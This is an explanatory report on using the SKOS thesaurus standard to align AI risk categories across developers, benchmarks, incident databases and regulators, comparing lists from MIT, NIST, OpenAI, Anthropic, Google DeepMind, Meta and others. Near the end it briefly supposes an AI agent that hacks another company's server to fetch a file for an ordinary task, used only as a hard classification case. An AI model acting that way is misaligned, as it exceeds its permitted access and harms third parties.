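# Can a SKOS vocabulary give AI developers and regulators shared risk categories?

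## How a thesaurus works and what SKOS adds

Organisations that build, test or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) sort its risks into categories so that they can count cases, compare systems and decide what to report, but they do not all use the same categories. Suppose a developer files a case under "cyber misuse" and a public database of AI incidents files the same kind of case under "AI-enabled hacking". Somebody who searches both sets of records for "cyber misuse" will miss the cases in the database. The problem is harder to notice when two organisations use the same term for different risks. A regulator may use "cyber risk" for attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, while the developer uses it for attacks that people carry out with AI systems. Anyone who adds their totals together will count two different kinds of attack as one.

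Librarians faced both problems decades ago and addressed them with the thesaurus. A thesaurus is a controlled vocabulary, a maintained list of approved terms in which each term stands for one concept. It also records synonyms and the links between broader, narrower and related concepts. The Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS) is a standard for publishing such vocabularies as data on the web. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, issued it in August 2009. In a SKOS vocabulary every concept has its own web address, which a company's safety report, an incident record and a regulation could all cite. Both the mechanics of SKOS and work that people must do themselves affect whether the address would have the same meaning in all three documents and whether an outsider could check.

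### What a thesaurus does

The compiler of a thesaurus for information retrieval chooses one preferred term from a set of synonyms and points the others to it, whereas Roget's Thesaurus offers a writer several words for one idea. This is meant to get the person who indexes a document and the person who later searches for it to "choose the same term for the same concept", an aim that Dextre Clarke's *Thesaurus (for information retrieval)* takes from the international standard. The compiler also separates the meanings of ambiguous words so that each preferred term has only one.

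Software can use the links between concepts to extend a search. Dextre Clarke gives the example of a search for "packaging AND fruit". Software that follows the narrower links under "fruit" will also find papers about packaging any of the hundreds of fruits listed there, including those the searcher didn't think of. Similarly, a search for "malicious use" of AI could find every case filed under one of its narrower categories.

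Dextre Clarke also reports that in 1980 Foskett listed seven purposes for a thesaurus. Six were aspects of retrieval. The other was to standardise how people in a field use their terms, which Foskett thought desirable rather than realistic. People who want a shared vocabulary of AI risk want standardisation above all, so they would be relying on a thesaurus for the purpose Foskett doubted it could achieve.

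The information retrieval thesaurus grew out of the post-war effort to index scientific and technical literature. Roberts (1984), in *The Pre-history of the Information Retrieval Thesaurus*, dates its modern history from 1947 and the first fully operational example from 1959. An American engineering thesaurus of 1967 spread the tags BT (broader term), NT (narrower term) and RT (related term), which thesauri still use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published guidelines for thesauri in one language in 1974 and for multilingual ones in 1985, then replaced both with ISO 25964. Part 1 (2011) covers building a thesaurus, and Part 2 (2013) covers mapping one vocabulary to another. Both parts are under revision. DIN, the German standards body, dates the final draft of a new Part 1 to August 2026 in its listing *ISO/FDIS 25964-1* (2026), and the start of work on a new Part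 2 to the same month in *Information and documentation*. An earlier draft of the new Part 1 lists artificial intelligence among the uses of a thesaurus, along with web navigation and author tagging, according to ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 25964-1* (2025).

For much of this history, the standards blurred the difference between a word and the concept it names. *From ISO 2788 to ISO 25964* (Dextre Clarke and Zeng, 2012) illustrates the problem with a false syllogism: Socrates is a man, "man" is a word of three letters, therefore Socrates is a word of three letters. Human readers see the error, but software can make it if it stores statements about the word in the same form as statements about the concept. The old tags encouraged the confusion, since a link marked "broader term" actually connects two concepts. ISO 25964 and SKOS both keep concepts and terms separate in their data. A regulation could therefore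 cite the concept of an AI risk, and the citation would remain valid if the name changed.

NISO's *ISO 25964*, the official web page for the standard, explains that Part 1 gives advice on choosing concepts and organizing them into a good thesaurus, and that SKOS is the next step, used to put the thesaurus on the web. SKOS does not fix a bad thesaurus in the process.

### A small scheme for cyber misuse

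SKOS data consist of three-part statements, each with a subject, a property and a value. The underlying format is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), the W3C's general model for data on the web, and Turtle is a compact way of writing it down. Here is an invented scheme for the developer's category:

```turtle
ex:airisk  a skos:ConceptScheme .
ex:r017    a skos:Concept ;
    skos:inScheme   ex:airisk ;
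    skos:prefLabel  "cyber misuse"@en , "utilisation à des fins de cyberattaque"@fr ;
    skos:altLabel   "AI-enabled hacking"@en , "offensive cyber use"@en ;
    skos:scopeNote  "Use where a person attacks computers with the help of an AI system. Excludes attacks on the AI system itself."@en ;
    skos:broader    ex:r003 .
ex:r003    a skos:Concept ;
    skos:inScheme   ex:airisk ;
    skos:prefLabel  "malicious use"@en .
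```

The prefixes "ex:" and "skos:" abbreviate web addresses, which a real file would spell out in two more lines at the top. The letter "a" means "is a", a semicolon means that the next line has the same subject, and a comma adds another value for the same property. The file defines a concept scheme for AI risks containing a concept, r017, whose approved name is "cyber misuse" in English and "utilisation à des fins de cyberattaque" in French. Its other English names are "AI-enabled hacking" and "offensive cyber use". The concept covers cases where a person attacks computers with the help of an AI system, but not attacks on the AI system itself. Its broader concept is r003, "malicious use".

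*SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Reference* (Miles and Bechhofer, 2009), the text of the standard, describes a concept as an idea or notion, a "unit of thought", and says that what counts as one is subjective. According to the W3C's user guide, *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Primer* (Isaac and Summers, 2009), a publisher creates a concept by coining an identifier and then stating that the thing it names is a concept. The identifier is a URI, usually a web address in practice, and Isaac and Summers encourage publishers to pick addresses that lead to a description of the concept. They use readable identifiers such as "ex:animals", but the invented scheme uses bare numbers because a readable identifier becomes outdated when the concept's name changes. Organisations that already number their categories can also keep those codes as "notations" attached to the concepts.

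The concept scheme is the whole vocabulary, and it has its own identifier. One concept may belong to several schemes. Isaac and Summers imagine a cat specialist who takes the concept "cats" from someone else's list of animals, puts it in a new scheme and adds "Abyssinian cats" and "Siamese cats" under it. A regulator could likewise adopt the developer's concept r017 under its existing identifier and add narrower concepts for the cases that matter in law. Nobody would then need to translate r017 between the two lists, since both contain the same concept.

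Labels come in three kinds. The preferred label is the one approved name in a given language, and alternative labels record synonyms, near-synonyms and abbreviations. A hidden label, typically a common misspelling such as "cybre misuse", helps a search engine find the concept but doesn't appear on the page. A concept may have at most one preferred label per language tag, so adding "cyber abuse"@en as a second preferred label to r017 would make the data inconsistent. The same string in the same language also can't be more than one kind of label for a concept. Because the limit on preferred labels applies to each tag, a concept can have more than one preferred label in English. Miles and Bechhofer treat "en" and "en-GB" as different tags, and give an example with "color" as the preferred label under one and "colour" under the other.

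Alternative labels can also make incidents harder to count if a publisher uses them for narrower concepts. For example, a publisher might list "phishing" as an alternative label of "cyber misuse" because phishing is one form of it. Nobody could then separate the phishing cases from other cyber misuse. Thesaurus builders call this practice upward posting, and Isaac and Summers advise against it. Their example is a concept "rocks" with "basalt", "granite" and "slate" as its alternative labels. Basalt should instead be a concept of its own under rocks.

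SKOS uses notes to explain concepts. A definition gives a concept's full intended meaning, and a scope note gives partial guidance, especially on the limits of its use. Other properties hold examples, the concept's history, editors' reminders and individual changes. Isaac and Summers show a history note recording that the heading "Cruelty to children", used from 1952 to 1975, became "child abuse", and a change note recording that someone moved the concept "tomato" from fruits to vegetables. Such changes matter to an auditor because cases filed under a concept before it moved count towards its old category.

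### Links inside a scheme

The property "broader" is easy to read backwards. The line `ex:r017 skos:broader ex:r003` means that r017 *has the broader concept* r003, so the more general concept comes second. "Narrower" is the inverse, and software can infer either from the other. A concept may have several broader concepts. For example, "cyber misuse" could sit under both "malicious use" and "threats to infrastructure", and a report that added the totals for those two broader concepts would count each cyber misuse case twice.

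"Broader" is not defined as transitive in SKOS, so if A has the broader concept B, and B has the broader concept C, it does not follow that A has the broader concept C. Isaac and Summers explain why with a hierarchy that places cars under vehicles and wheels under cars. Each step is acceptable in a library catalogue, but a wheel is not a kind of vehicle. An AI risk list could go wrong in the same way if its editors put "stolen passwords" under "cyber misuse" and "cyber misuse" under "malicious use". Passwords are something attackers take, so it would be odd to conclude that they are a kind of malicious use.

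A search that covers a whole branch still needs the indirect links, and SKOS has a second property for them, "broaderTransitive". Publishers do not normally write these links themselves. Instead, software treats every "broader" link as a "broaderTransitive" link too, and chains those together. This keeps the direct parent that an editor chose separate from the more distant ancestors that software infers, which a plain hierarchy would merge. An evaluator who uses the inferred links to report "all malicious use" relies on every editor's choice along the way, including any like the wheels example.

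"Related" links concepts when neither is more general than the other, as with birds and ornithology. The link holds in both directions, but if A is related to B and B to C, it doesn't follow that A is related to C. Isaac and Summers trace a path from the Renaissance to humanism, then to philosophical anthropology, the philosophy of mind and finally cognitive science. Each step makes sense, but the Renaissance has little to do with cognitive science. A formal rule keeps "related" links separate from hierarchical ones. If B is an ancestor of A at any distance, A and B may not also be "related".

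### Links between schemes

When two organisations keep separate schemes, a mapping records how a concept in one corresponds to a concept in the other. SKOS has five types of mapping.

| Mapping | Meaning | Holds in both directions? | Chains by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactMatch | The two concepts are interchangeable across a wide range of search applications | Yes | Yes |
| closeMatch | They are interchangeable in some search applications | Yes | No |
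| broadMatch | The second concept is more general | No, the reverse is narrowMatch | No |
| narrowMatch | The second concept is more specific | No, the reverse is broadMatch | No |
| relatedMatch | They are associated and neither is more general | Yes | No |

Isaac and Summers illustrate several of these matches with a general list of animals and the vocabulary of an "obsessed egg-seller". "Animal" in the general list is an exact match for the egg-seller's "animals". "Platypus" has a broad match in "animals that lay eggs" and a related match in "eggs". The developer's "cyber misuse" might have a broad match in a regulator's "serious cybersecurity incident", if the regulator's category also includes attacks that don't use AI.

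Exact match is the strongest link and the riskiest. It is symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A) and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). Linked concepts therefore form groups in which every member counts as equivalent to every other, and one wrong link between two groups merges them. Suppose five organisations have correctly matched their versions of "cyber misuse", and four others have done the same for "attacks on AI systems". If somebody mistakenly records an exact match between one concept in each group, software will infer another 19, making 5 × 4 = 20 false equivalences. Miles and Bechhofer left close match non-transitive to avoid such "compound errors", and a cautious editor joining several AI risk lists has reason to prefer it.

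The rules also support fewer inferences than a reader might expect. If A is an exact match for B, and B has a broad match in C, it does not follow in SKOS that C is broader than A. An application that needs this conclusion must add its own rule. SKOS does forbid two concepts from being both an exact match and a broad, narrow or related match.

The Web Ontology Language (OWL), the W3C's language for formal models, has a property called "sameAs" that is stronger than exact match. It means that two identifiers name the same thing, so everything true of one is true of the other. Isaac and Summers warn against using it for mappings. If it linked the egg-seller's "animals" to the general list's "animal", the single resulting concept would have two preferred labels in English, which breaks the rule above, and would take on the links and notes of both lists. With exact match, each concept keeps its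 own label, notes and place in its own scheme.

All of these definitions come from information retrieval. Two concepts are an exact match if a searcher could use either one and be content with the results. A regulator needs to know whether a case under one heading creates the same duties as a case under the other. Two categories could be an exact match for searching but create different duties, for instance because one covers only attacks above a certain amount of damage. SKOS has no mapping type for legal equivalence, but a community can define more specific properties and attach them to the standard ones.

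Anyone can publish a mapping between two lists, even with no connection to either. Isaac and Summers observe that a vocabulary's original designer might consider some of the mappings to it wrong. Once software has merged the data, it will still treat an outsider's broad match as an ordinary "broader" link, because the standard defines a broad match as a kind of "broader" link. An auditor has to know where each statement came from to tell the publisher's own hierarchy from an outsider's additions. Tracking sources was a candidate requirement for SKOS but ended up outside its scope. Isaac and Summers point to other W3C tools for this, such as named graphs, which keep each source's statements in a labelled set.

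### What SKOS leaves unchecked

Miles and Bechhofer define the main SKOS model in 46 numbered statements. Only six are integrity conditions, which are rules that data can break. Two stop a file from mixing up concepts, schemes and collections (labelled groups of concepts). Two are the rules on labels, one keeps "related" links separate from the hierarchy, and one keeps exact matches separate from the other mappings. The remaining statements only allow software to draw inferences. SKOS has no formal test of conformance.

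SKOS's rules allow many flaws in a vocabulary. A scheme can define "cyber misuse" as "bad things involving computers", or list "cyber misuse" and "AI-enabled hacking" as separate concepts with identical scope notes. Two concepts can overlap by half with no record of where one stops. A hierarchy can even be circular, with A broader than B and B broader than A.

The most awkward gap is that SKOS allows two risks to have the same name. Isaac and Summers recommend that no two concepts in a scheme share a preferred label in the same language, but they note that the SKOS model does not enforce this. A regulator could publish a scheme with two concepts both called "cyber risk", and it would still be consistent SKOS. Software would distinguish the two by their identifiers, but a person reading only the labels could not tell them apart.

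Missing information is never an error in SKOS. SKOS rests on the open world assumption, which means that the absence of a statement in one place proves nothing, because someone may have made it elsewhere on the web. A concept with no definition or no label is therefore valid. For the same reason, a publisher can state that certain concepts belong to a scheme, but not that *only* those belong. An auditor who needs the complete list of categories in force on a given day can't get it from SKOS statements alone. The publisher has to issue a dated file and vouch that it is complete.

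This looseness was deliberate. Miles and Bechhofer wanted a format that could represent thesauri, library classifications, subject headings and taxonomies (sets of categories, usually in a hierarchy) without restructuring them, so they left out rules they doubted would suit everyone. Communities can add stricter rules of their own. For example, the publisher of an AI risk scheme could reject any concept without a definition, check for circular links and duplicate names before every release, and publish the checks. Software can do all of this, but someone has to read the definitions against real cases to judge whether two of them overlap in practice.

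### Why a SKOS vocabulary is not a formal ontology

A formal ontology is a model whose classes and relations are defined in logic, usually in OWL, so that software can draw conclusions about the things in the model. In an example from Miles and Bechhofer, a modeller declares that dogs and cats are classes with no members in common, then declares an animal that belongs to both, and the software reports a contradiction.

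An ontology of AI incidents could work in the same way. It might define cyber misuse as a subclass of malicious use, and state that every case of malicious use involves a person who intends harm and that no accident does. If an analyst then filed one event as both an accident and cyber misuse, the software would report a contradiction. It would not report one with the SKOS scheme above. The "broader" link from r017 to r003 records how the editors arranged their vocabulary, and does not mean that every case of r017 is a case of r003. Miles and Bechhofer describe SKOS data as facts about the thesaurus, such as which label a concept has, rather than claims about how the world is arranged.

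Miles and Bechhofer defined SKOS itself in OWL, so SKOS is an ontology of a sort, but one that describes vocabularies. It has a class of concepts and a property for preferred labels. In a SKOS vocabulary, "cyber misuse" is a single member of the class of concepts, and anyone who wants a class of cyber misuse incidents has to define it separately.

A thesaurus can be turned into an ontology, but Miles and Bechhofer describe the work as intellectually demanding, slow and therefore costly. For AI risk, much of that work would be reaching agreement. Whoever writes the rule about intent would have to decide, for every organisation that uses the ontology, whether a researcher who breaks into a computer by mistake has committed cyber misuse. The editors of a SKOS scheme can put a sentence about intent in the scope note without settling every case. That makes a SKOS vocabulary much easier to agree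 on, but the agreement is worth less, because two organisations may adopt the same label and read the note differently.

In everyday use, "ontology" covers much more than this. Dextre Clarke remarks that people with little training in the field often build a filing structure in whatever way is easiest and call it a "classification scheme", a "thesaurus" or an "ontology" depending on fashion. Someone who calls for a "shared ontology of AI risk" may therefore want only an agreed list of categories with definitions, which SKOS can supply, or may want a logical model, which it can't. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), a small formal model of AI systems and their risks, is an ontology in the strict sense, and the companion Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies categories for it.

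### Four requirements for a shared vocabulary

For developers, evaluators, incident databases and regulators to all cite one vocabulary, or several linked ones, and for outsiders to audit the result, each category needs a stable identity and a traceable history. Categories must also translate reliably between lists, and people must apply them consistently to cases. SKOS helps much more with some of these requirements than with others.

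Stable identity means that an identifier printed in a safety report today will still name the same concept years later and still lead to a description of it. SKOS separates the identifier from the label, so a publisher can rename "cyber misuse" without breaking citations. But the publisher is responsible for keeping identifiers stable, because SKOS does not specify what looking up an identifier must return, or prevent an editor from keeping r017 and changing its meaning without notice.

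Organisations will keep their own lists for different purposes, so somebody also has to record correctly how the lists correspond. SKOS provides five mapping types and clear rules about what follows from each. A person who knows both lists still has to judge whether each mapping is correct, and an auditor will want to know who that person was and what they compared.

A vocabulary is applied consistently when two people who read about the same incident independently file it under the same concept. SKOS helps least with this. It has no property for linking a document to the concept it is about, and Isaac and Summers refer publishers to Dublin Core, a separate set of properties for describing documents. A definition or scope note can explain how to file hard cases, but only people can apply it. Libraries used to rely on trained indexers for this, but Dextre Clarke reports that they are now hard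 to find. A company or agency that files AI incidents may well have no trained indexers.

A concept's history is traceable if an auditor can recover the wording that applied when somebody cited it. A SKOS change note can record an author and a date, but the notes are optional, and keeping complete earlier versions of a scheme requires version control outside SKOS. If the publisher of the invented scheme rewrote the scope note of r017 to include attacks on AI systems and left no change note, the file would still be valid SKOS. Somebody reading last year's safety report would follow the identifier to the new wording and see no sign that it had changed.

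## The lists of AI risks that developers, evaluators and regulators use

A set of risk categories that developers, incident databases and regulators can all cite has to start from the many lists they already use. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 frameworks that classify AI risks and extracts 1,725 categories and subcategories from them. The results are kept in a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

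The database's 1,725 entries include duplicates. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) points out that if ten frameworks each have a category for leaks of personal data, the database has ten entries for it. The number of distinct risks must be much smaller. But nobody can merge the duplicates by matching names. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which in one framework means that a model might leak sensitive information from its training data, and in another means freedom from government surveillance.

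### How the MIT repository sorts its entries

Slattery and colleagues searched research databases in April 2024 and found 17,288 records, 43 of which met their criteria. Recommendations from experts and the public added 31 by December 2025, bringing the total to 74. The researchers excluded documents not in English and frameworks that cover only one sector or one kind of risk, such as a detailed taxonomy of cyberattacks, so there are more lists in use than these 74. All but five of the documents appeared after 2020, and 27 do not define which type of AI they cover.

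Five of the researchers copied each category's name, description and page number into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording. When they looked for a way to sort the entries, they found that some source frameworks explain how a risk comes about, while others describe the harm that results. The repository has two sets of categories because one set could not cover both.

The first is the Causal Taxonomy, which the team adapted from Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy. It records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. Each of these also has an "other" value for unclear or mixed cases. The second, the Domain Taxonomy, began as a 2022 list of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. The team tried to sort its entries with that list, found many that did not fit (mostly failures of AI safety, attacks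 on AI systems, and competition between developers), and added categories until the remaining entries fit. The result has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Using a chatbot to write malware would count as human, intentional and post-deployment in the first taxonomy, and would go under subdomain 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", in the second.

The team could not place about one entry in seven in either taxonomy, because the source was too vague or the entry wasn't a risk. One framework listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining the danger. Among the entries that the team could classify by cause, 42% list AI systems as the cause and 38% list humans, while 62% concern risks after deployment and 13% concern risks before it.

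The 74 frameworks mention an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest mentions 20. None could serve as a shared list of risks without additions, and most would need many. Only 3% mention the welfare of AI systems, and 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository's categories overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under "Misinformation" or "Malicious actors & misuse", and the team put each such entry in the single domain that seemed most relevant. One person coded each entry, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

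### What the developers track

The largest AI companies publish policies on the most dangerous things their models might do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy. These policies list far fewer risks than the repository because they cover only severe harm.

OpenAI uses two lists. The older one, the *Preparedness Framework*, tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The *Frontier Governance Framework* exists to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and has four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

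They also grade risks on different scales. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, an announcement about its then unreleased model Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework grades cyber offense in three numbered tiers and has no level called "critical". A Tier 1 model gives help that people could find in public sources or assists with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack. A reader has to compare the two definitions to work out which tier "critical" corresponds to.

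Anthropic lists cyberattack as a risk in some documents but not in others. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) sets four thresholds, none of them for cyberattack. Two cover chemical and biological weapons (one for known weapons, one for new ones), one covers misaligned systems (those that act against their developers' or users' goals) in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research in key fields. However, Anthropic includes "cyber offense" in the separate compliance framework it wrote for California's law, and an Anthropic policy proposal (2026) lists "offensive cyber operations" among four risks that the law should require developers to test for. In the scaling policy, Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and leaves the legal definition to its compliance documents.

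Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has three misuse domains (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation) and a fourth domain for machine learning research and misalignment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, reports that version 3.1 created the fourth domain in April 2026 by merging two earlier ones. Google DeepMind has published four versions since May 2024, so citations of its categories should include a version number.

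The fourth company, Meta, starts from outcomes. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers three areas: chemical and biological, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Within each area, Meta names specific catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to them, and asks how much a model would contribute to those scenarios.

These lists are similar, but they differ in which risks they include and how they classify them. Google DeepMind's list and OpenAI's governance framework include manipulation and radiological and nuclear threats, while Meta's three areas and Anthropic's four thresholds do not. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe their approach to manipulation as exploratory. AI that speeds up AI research is a separate category or threshold in the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind groups it with misalignment, and OpenAI's governance framework lists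 self-improvement as one of several possible sources of loss of control. A vocabulary editor who wanted a single concept for AI that speeds up AI research would first have to decide whether it is a risk in itself or a cause of one.

### Lists for tests, standards, law and incidents

Evaluators need finer categories, because they have to write test questions for each one. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, began in 2024 with twelve hazard categories, from violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and unqualified specialist advice. AIR 2024 is much larger, with 314 types of risk that Zeng and colleagues took from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies and arranged in four levels. Galdon Clavell and colleagues value AIR 2024 because each type can be traced to the wording of a rule and because the benchmark AIR-Bench tests models against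 the list, but they find 314 types too many for planning an audit.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 under the number AI 600-1. It names twelve areas of risk:

- CBRN information or capabilities
- confabulation (false output that a model presents with confidence)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
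- data privacy (for example, a model that leaks personal details)
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenization
- human-AI configuration (how people work with a system and rely on it)
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration (for example, flaws in parts from outside suppliers)

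Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the auditing firm Eticas, compared their own list of risks with these twelve. They found direct equivalents for seven areas and partial ones for four. Intellectual property had no equivalent, since an audit of a system can't settle questions of copyright or patents. Five of the twelve areas therefore did not match cleanly, even though both lists are recent and divide the field in the same way, which makes this close to the easiest case for a mapping.

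The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers how they can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It names four systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework, the company's public summary of its safety measures under the code, uses the same four categories. OpenAI took its definition of cyber offence from the code almost word for word. Its definition of loss of control combines the code's wording with language from California's law about conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI and the EU therefore define "loss of control" slightly differently, although they use the same name.

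China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. At the top level, the framework divides risks by where they come from. Endogenous risks arise in the technology itself, others arise from its application, and derivative risks are knock-on effects.

Incident databases describe events that have already happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, applies the three taxonomies in its *List of taxonomies*. One comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, and describes the harm and the sector where it occurred. The second, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what the AI system was for, which technology it used and how it failed. The third, from MIT, is the only one that would give an incident a risk category comparable to those of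 a developer or regulator. Outside contributors supply all three taxonomies and remain responsible for them.

Another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, had outgrown its categories, so its volunteers designed new ones. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) describe the new taxonomy, which has nine types of harm and 69 subtypes, in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. They complained that existing taxonomies had inconsistent names and definitions and reflected the goals of whoever made them. They meant theirs to build on the earlier ones, but it also added to the number of taxonomies.

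### Four ways to divide the field

Some of these differences would disappear if the editors agreed on definitions, but others would remain because the lists divide the field in different ways. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared 18 frameworks and found four such ways.

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital's computers. Lists organised by *what goes wrong*, such as MIT's domains, AIR 2024 and NIST AI 600-1, would put this under cyberattack or security. Lists organised by *lifecycle stage* sort risks by where they appear in the making and running of a system. In the main example, IBM's AI Risk Atlas, the ransomware would probably count as a problem with the model's output. TC260's framework is organised by *source of risk* and would presumably class the ransomware as an application risk, because the danger came from how somebody used the model.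 The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe organise risks by *principle*. Under the OECD's principles, the case would concern robustness and security.

None of these categories is a broader or narrower version of another. "Output" also includes a chatbot's wrong answer about train times, and "application" also includes a recruiter's careless use of a screening tool. An editor could record in SKOS that such categories are related, but this wouldn't help anyone convert incident counts from one list to the other. Galdon Clavell and colleagues had this problem with TC260 and mapped it only at the level of whole categories.

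The four divisions exist for practical reasons. Engineers want to know at which stage to fix a problem, auditors want to know which failure to test for, and governments that disagree about details can often agree on principles. A vocabulary could keep several divisions side by side and classify each case once under each, as the MIT repository does with cause and domain. This takes more work per case, and the people filing cases need the facts required to assign the extra categories. Incident reports often don't mention whether an outcome was intentional, for example.

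The companies' safety policies are not among the 18 frameworks, and they don't fit the scheme well. OpenAI's categories are risks, but its tiers describe what a model can do. Anthropic's thresholds also mostly describe abilities, while Meta starts with outcomes. A model can reach Tier 2 for cyber offense even if no one has used it in an attack. But a record in the AI Incident Database describes an event, and may not establish what else the model could have done. If both were labeled "cyber offense", a search would return them together, which could be useful, but it would make no sense to count them together.

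### Why lists mix harms, causes and controls

Many lists also mix different kinds of things together as risks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give a typical sequence: "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". Discriminatory outcomes are a harm, biased data is one cause of that harm, and a lack of diversity among developers may be why nobody noticed the bias. A flat list presents these as three separate risks, so three analysts could each reasonably file the same unfair hiring system under a different heading.

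MIT's domains contain the same mixture. "Environmental harm" is a harm, whereas "governance failure" and "lack of transparency or interpretability" are conditions that make other harms more likely or harder to correct. NIST's "value chain and component integration" is also a condition. Part of the mixture in MIT's repository comes from its sources, because Slattery and colleagues aimed to record each framework's risks as its authors presented them.

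Controls enter the lists of risks through laws and management standards, which set out what an organisation should do and so often have activities as headings. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to assess the impact of their systems. Someone who looks for discrimination in that standard will find an instruction to carry out an assessment. Galdon Clavell and colleagues linked discrimination to this assessment with a close match, and explained that they avoid exact matches in such cases because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing. Even a close match seems too strong here, and "related" would be safer, because someone looking for cases of discrimination would not be satisfied with a list of impact assessments.

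It is hard to avoid mixing causes and outcomes in these lists, because each group of users names what it can act on. Engineers can fix the data, managers can hire differently, and courts deal with the outcome. Eticas addresses this by reserving its categories for risks and using a separate field to list how each risk appears.

### One risk in six lists

The table follows AI-assisted cyberattack, meaning that a person attacks computers with the help of an AI system, through six of the lists.

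| List | Name | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository, Slattery and colleagues | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Using AI to make cyber weapons, such as cheaper or more effective malware; also all other weapons | Attacks on AI systems (2.2); fraud and scams (4.3) |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Information security | Easier hacking, malware and phishing; also attacks on AI systems and theft of model weights | CBRN weapons, which have their own area; there is no minimum scale of harm |
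| OpenAI, governance framework | Cyber offense | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems | Small or simple attacks; theft of OpenAI's own models, which comes under security |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber | Help with developing, preparing or executing a cyberattack | For the threshold, any harm short of "severe scale" or that would happen without generative AI |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | No category | No threshold of its own | Cyberattack as a separate risk, which Anthropic covers in its compliance framework |
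| Meta | Cybersecurity | Catastrophic outcomes to which a model would substantially contribute, with state or non-state attackers | Attacks without a catastrophic outcome |

If a beginner used a chatbot to write ransomware and locked the computers of one dental practice, the case would belong in MIT's subdomain 4.2 and NIST's "information security" area. It would fall within Google DeepMind's domain but far below its threshold, and it would be too small for OpenAI's or Meta's category. If an AI company stole a rival's model weights by hacking, without help from AI, NIST's area would still cover the theft, but MIT's 2.2 would fit it better than 4.2. The developers treat such thefts as a matter of protecting their models and have no risk category for them.

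The most awkward cyberattack to classify is one with no human attacker, because the lists often assign categories according to who attacked and why. Suppose an AI agent working on an ordinary task breaks into another company's server because it needs a file. In the MIT taxonomy, this seems to fall under AI pursuing its own goals (7.1) or AI possessing dangerous capabilities (7.2), whose description includes cyber-offense. It may not belong in domain 4, which is for malicious actors. OpenAI's definition of loss of control mentions models that evade the controls of their developer or user, so the case could go there, or under cyber offense if the attack was large enough.

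OpenAI's "cyber offense" is narrower than MIT's 4.2, which also includes small attacks and every other kind of weapon, so mapping it to 4.2 as a broad match is fairly clear. MIT's 4.2 and NIST's "information security" are harder to map because they only partly overlap. Both include AI-written malware, but only 4.2 includes autonomous weapons, and only NIST's area includes attacks on AI systems. SKOS has no mapping type for a partial overlap, so an editor would have to choose between a close match, which suggests too much agreement, and a related match, which suggests too little. Splitting both categories into smaller concepts would solve the problem, but the editor can't split a category that belongs to NIST.

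### Which lists software can cite

Very few of these lists give their categories web addresses. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) reviewed taxonomies of AI risk in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* and found that most exist only as text in research papers. They name two exceptions that software can read, the Eticas taxonomy and IBM's AI Risk Atlas. Both drew on earlier work by Golpayegani and colleagues, who built the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR). Eticas publishes its established categories in SKOS, with a permanent address for each. The AI Vulnerability Database, which collects weaknesses in AI systems, publishes its taxonomy as a schema that specifies which fields a record must have in JSON, a common format for exchanging data.

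The MIT repository is a set of spreadsheets. Golpayegani and colleagues don't count this as machine-readable, because they want a format that records what each row is and how it relates to the others, so that a program can use the categories without a person first explaining the columns. MIT numbers its subdomains, and "4.2" is easier to cite than "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". But the number needs to be cited with its edition, because the AI Incident Database describes MIT's domain taxonomy as having 23 categories, and the 2026 edition has 24.

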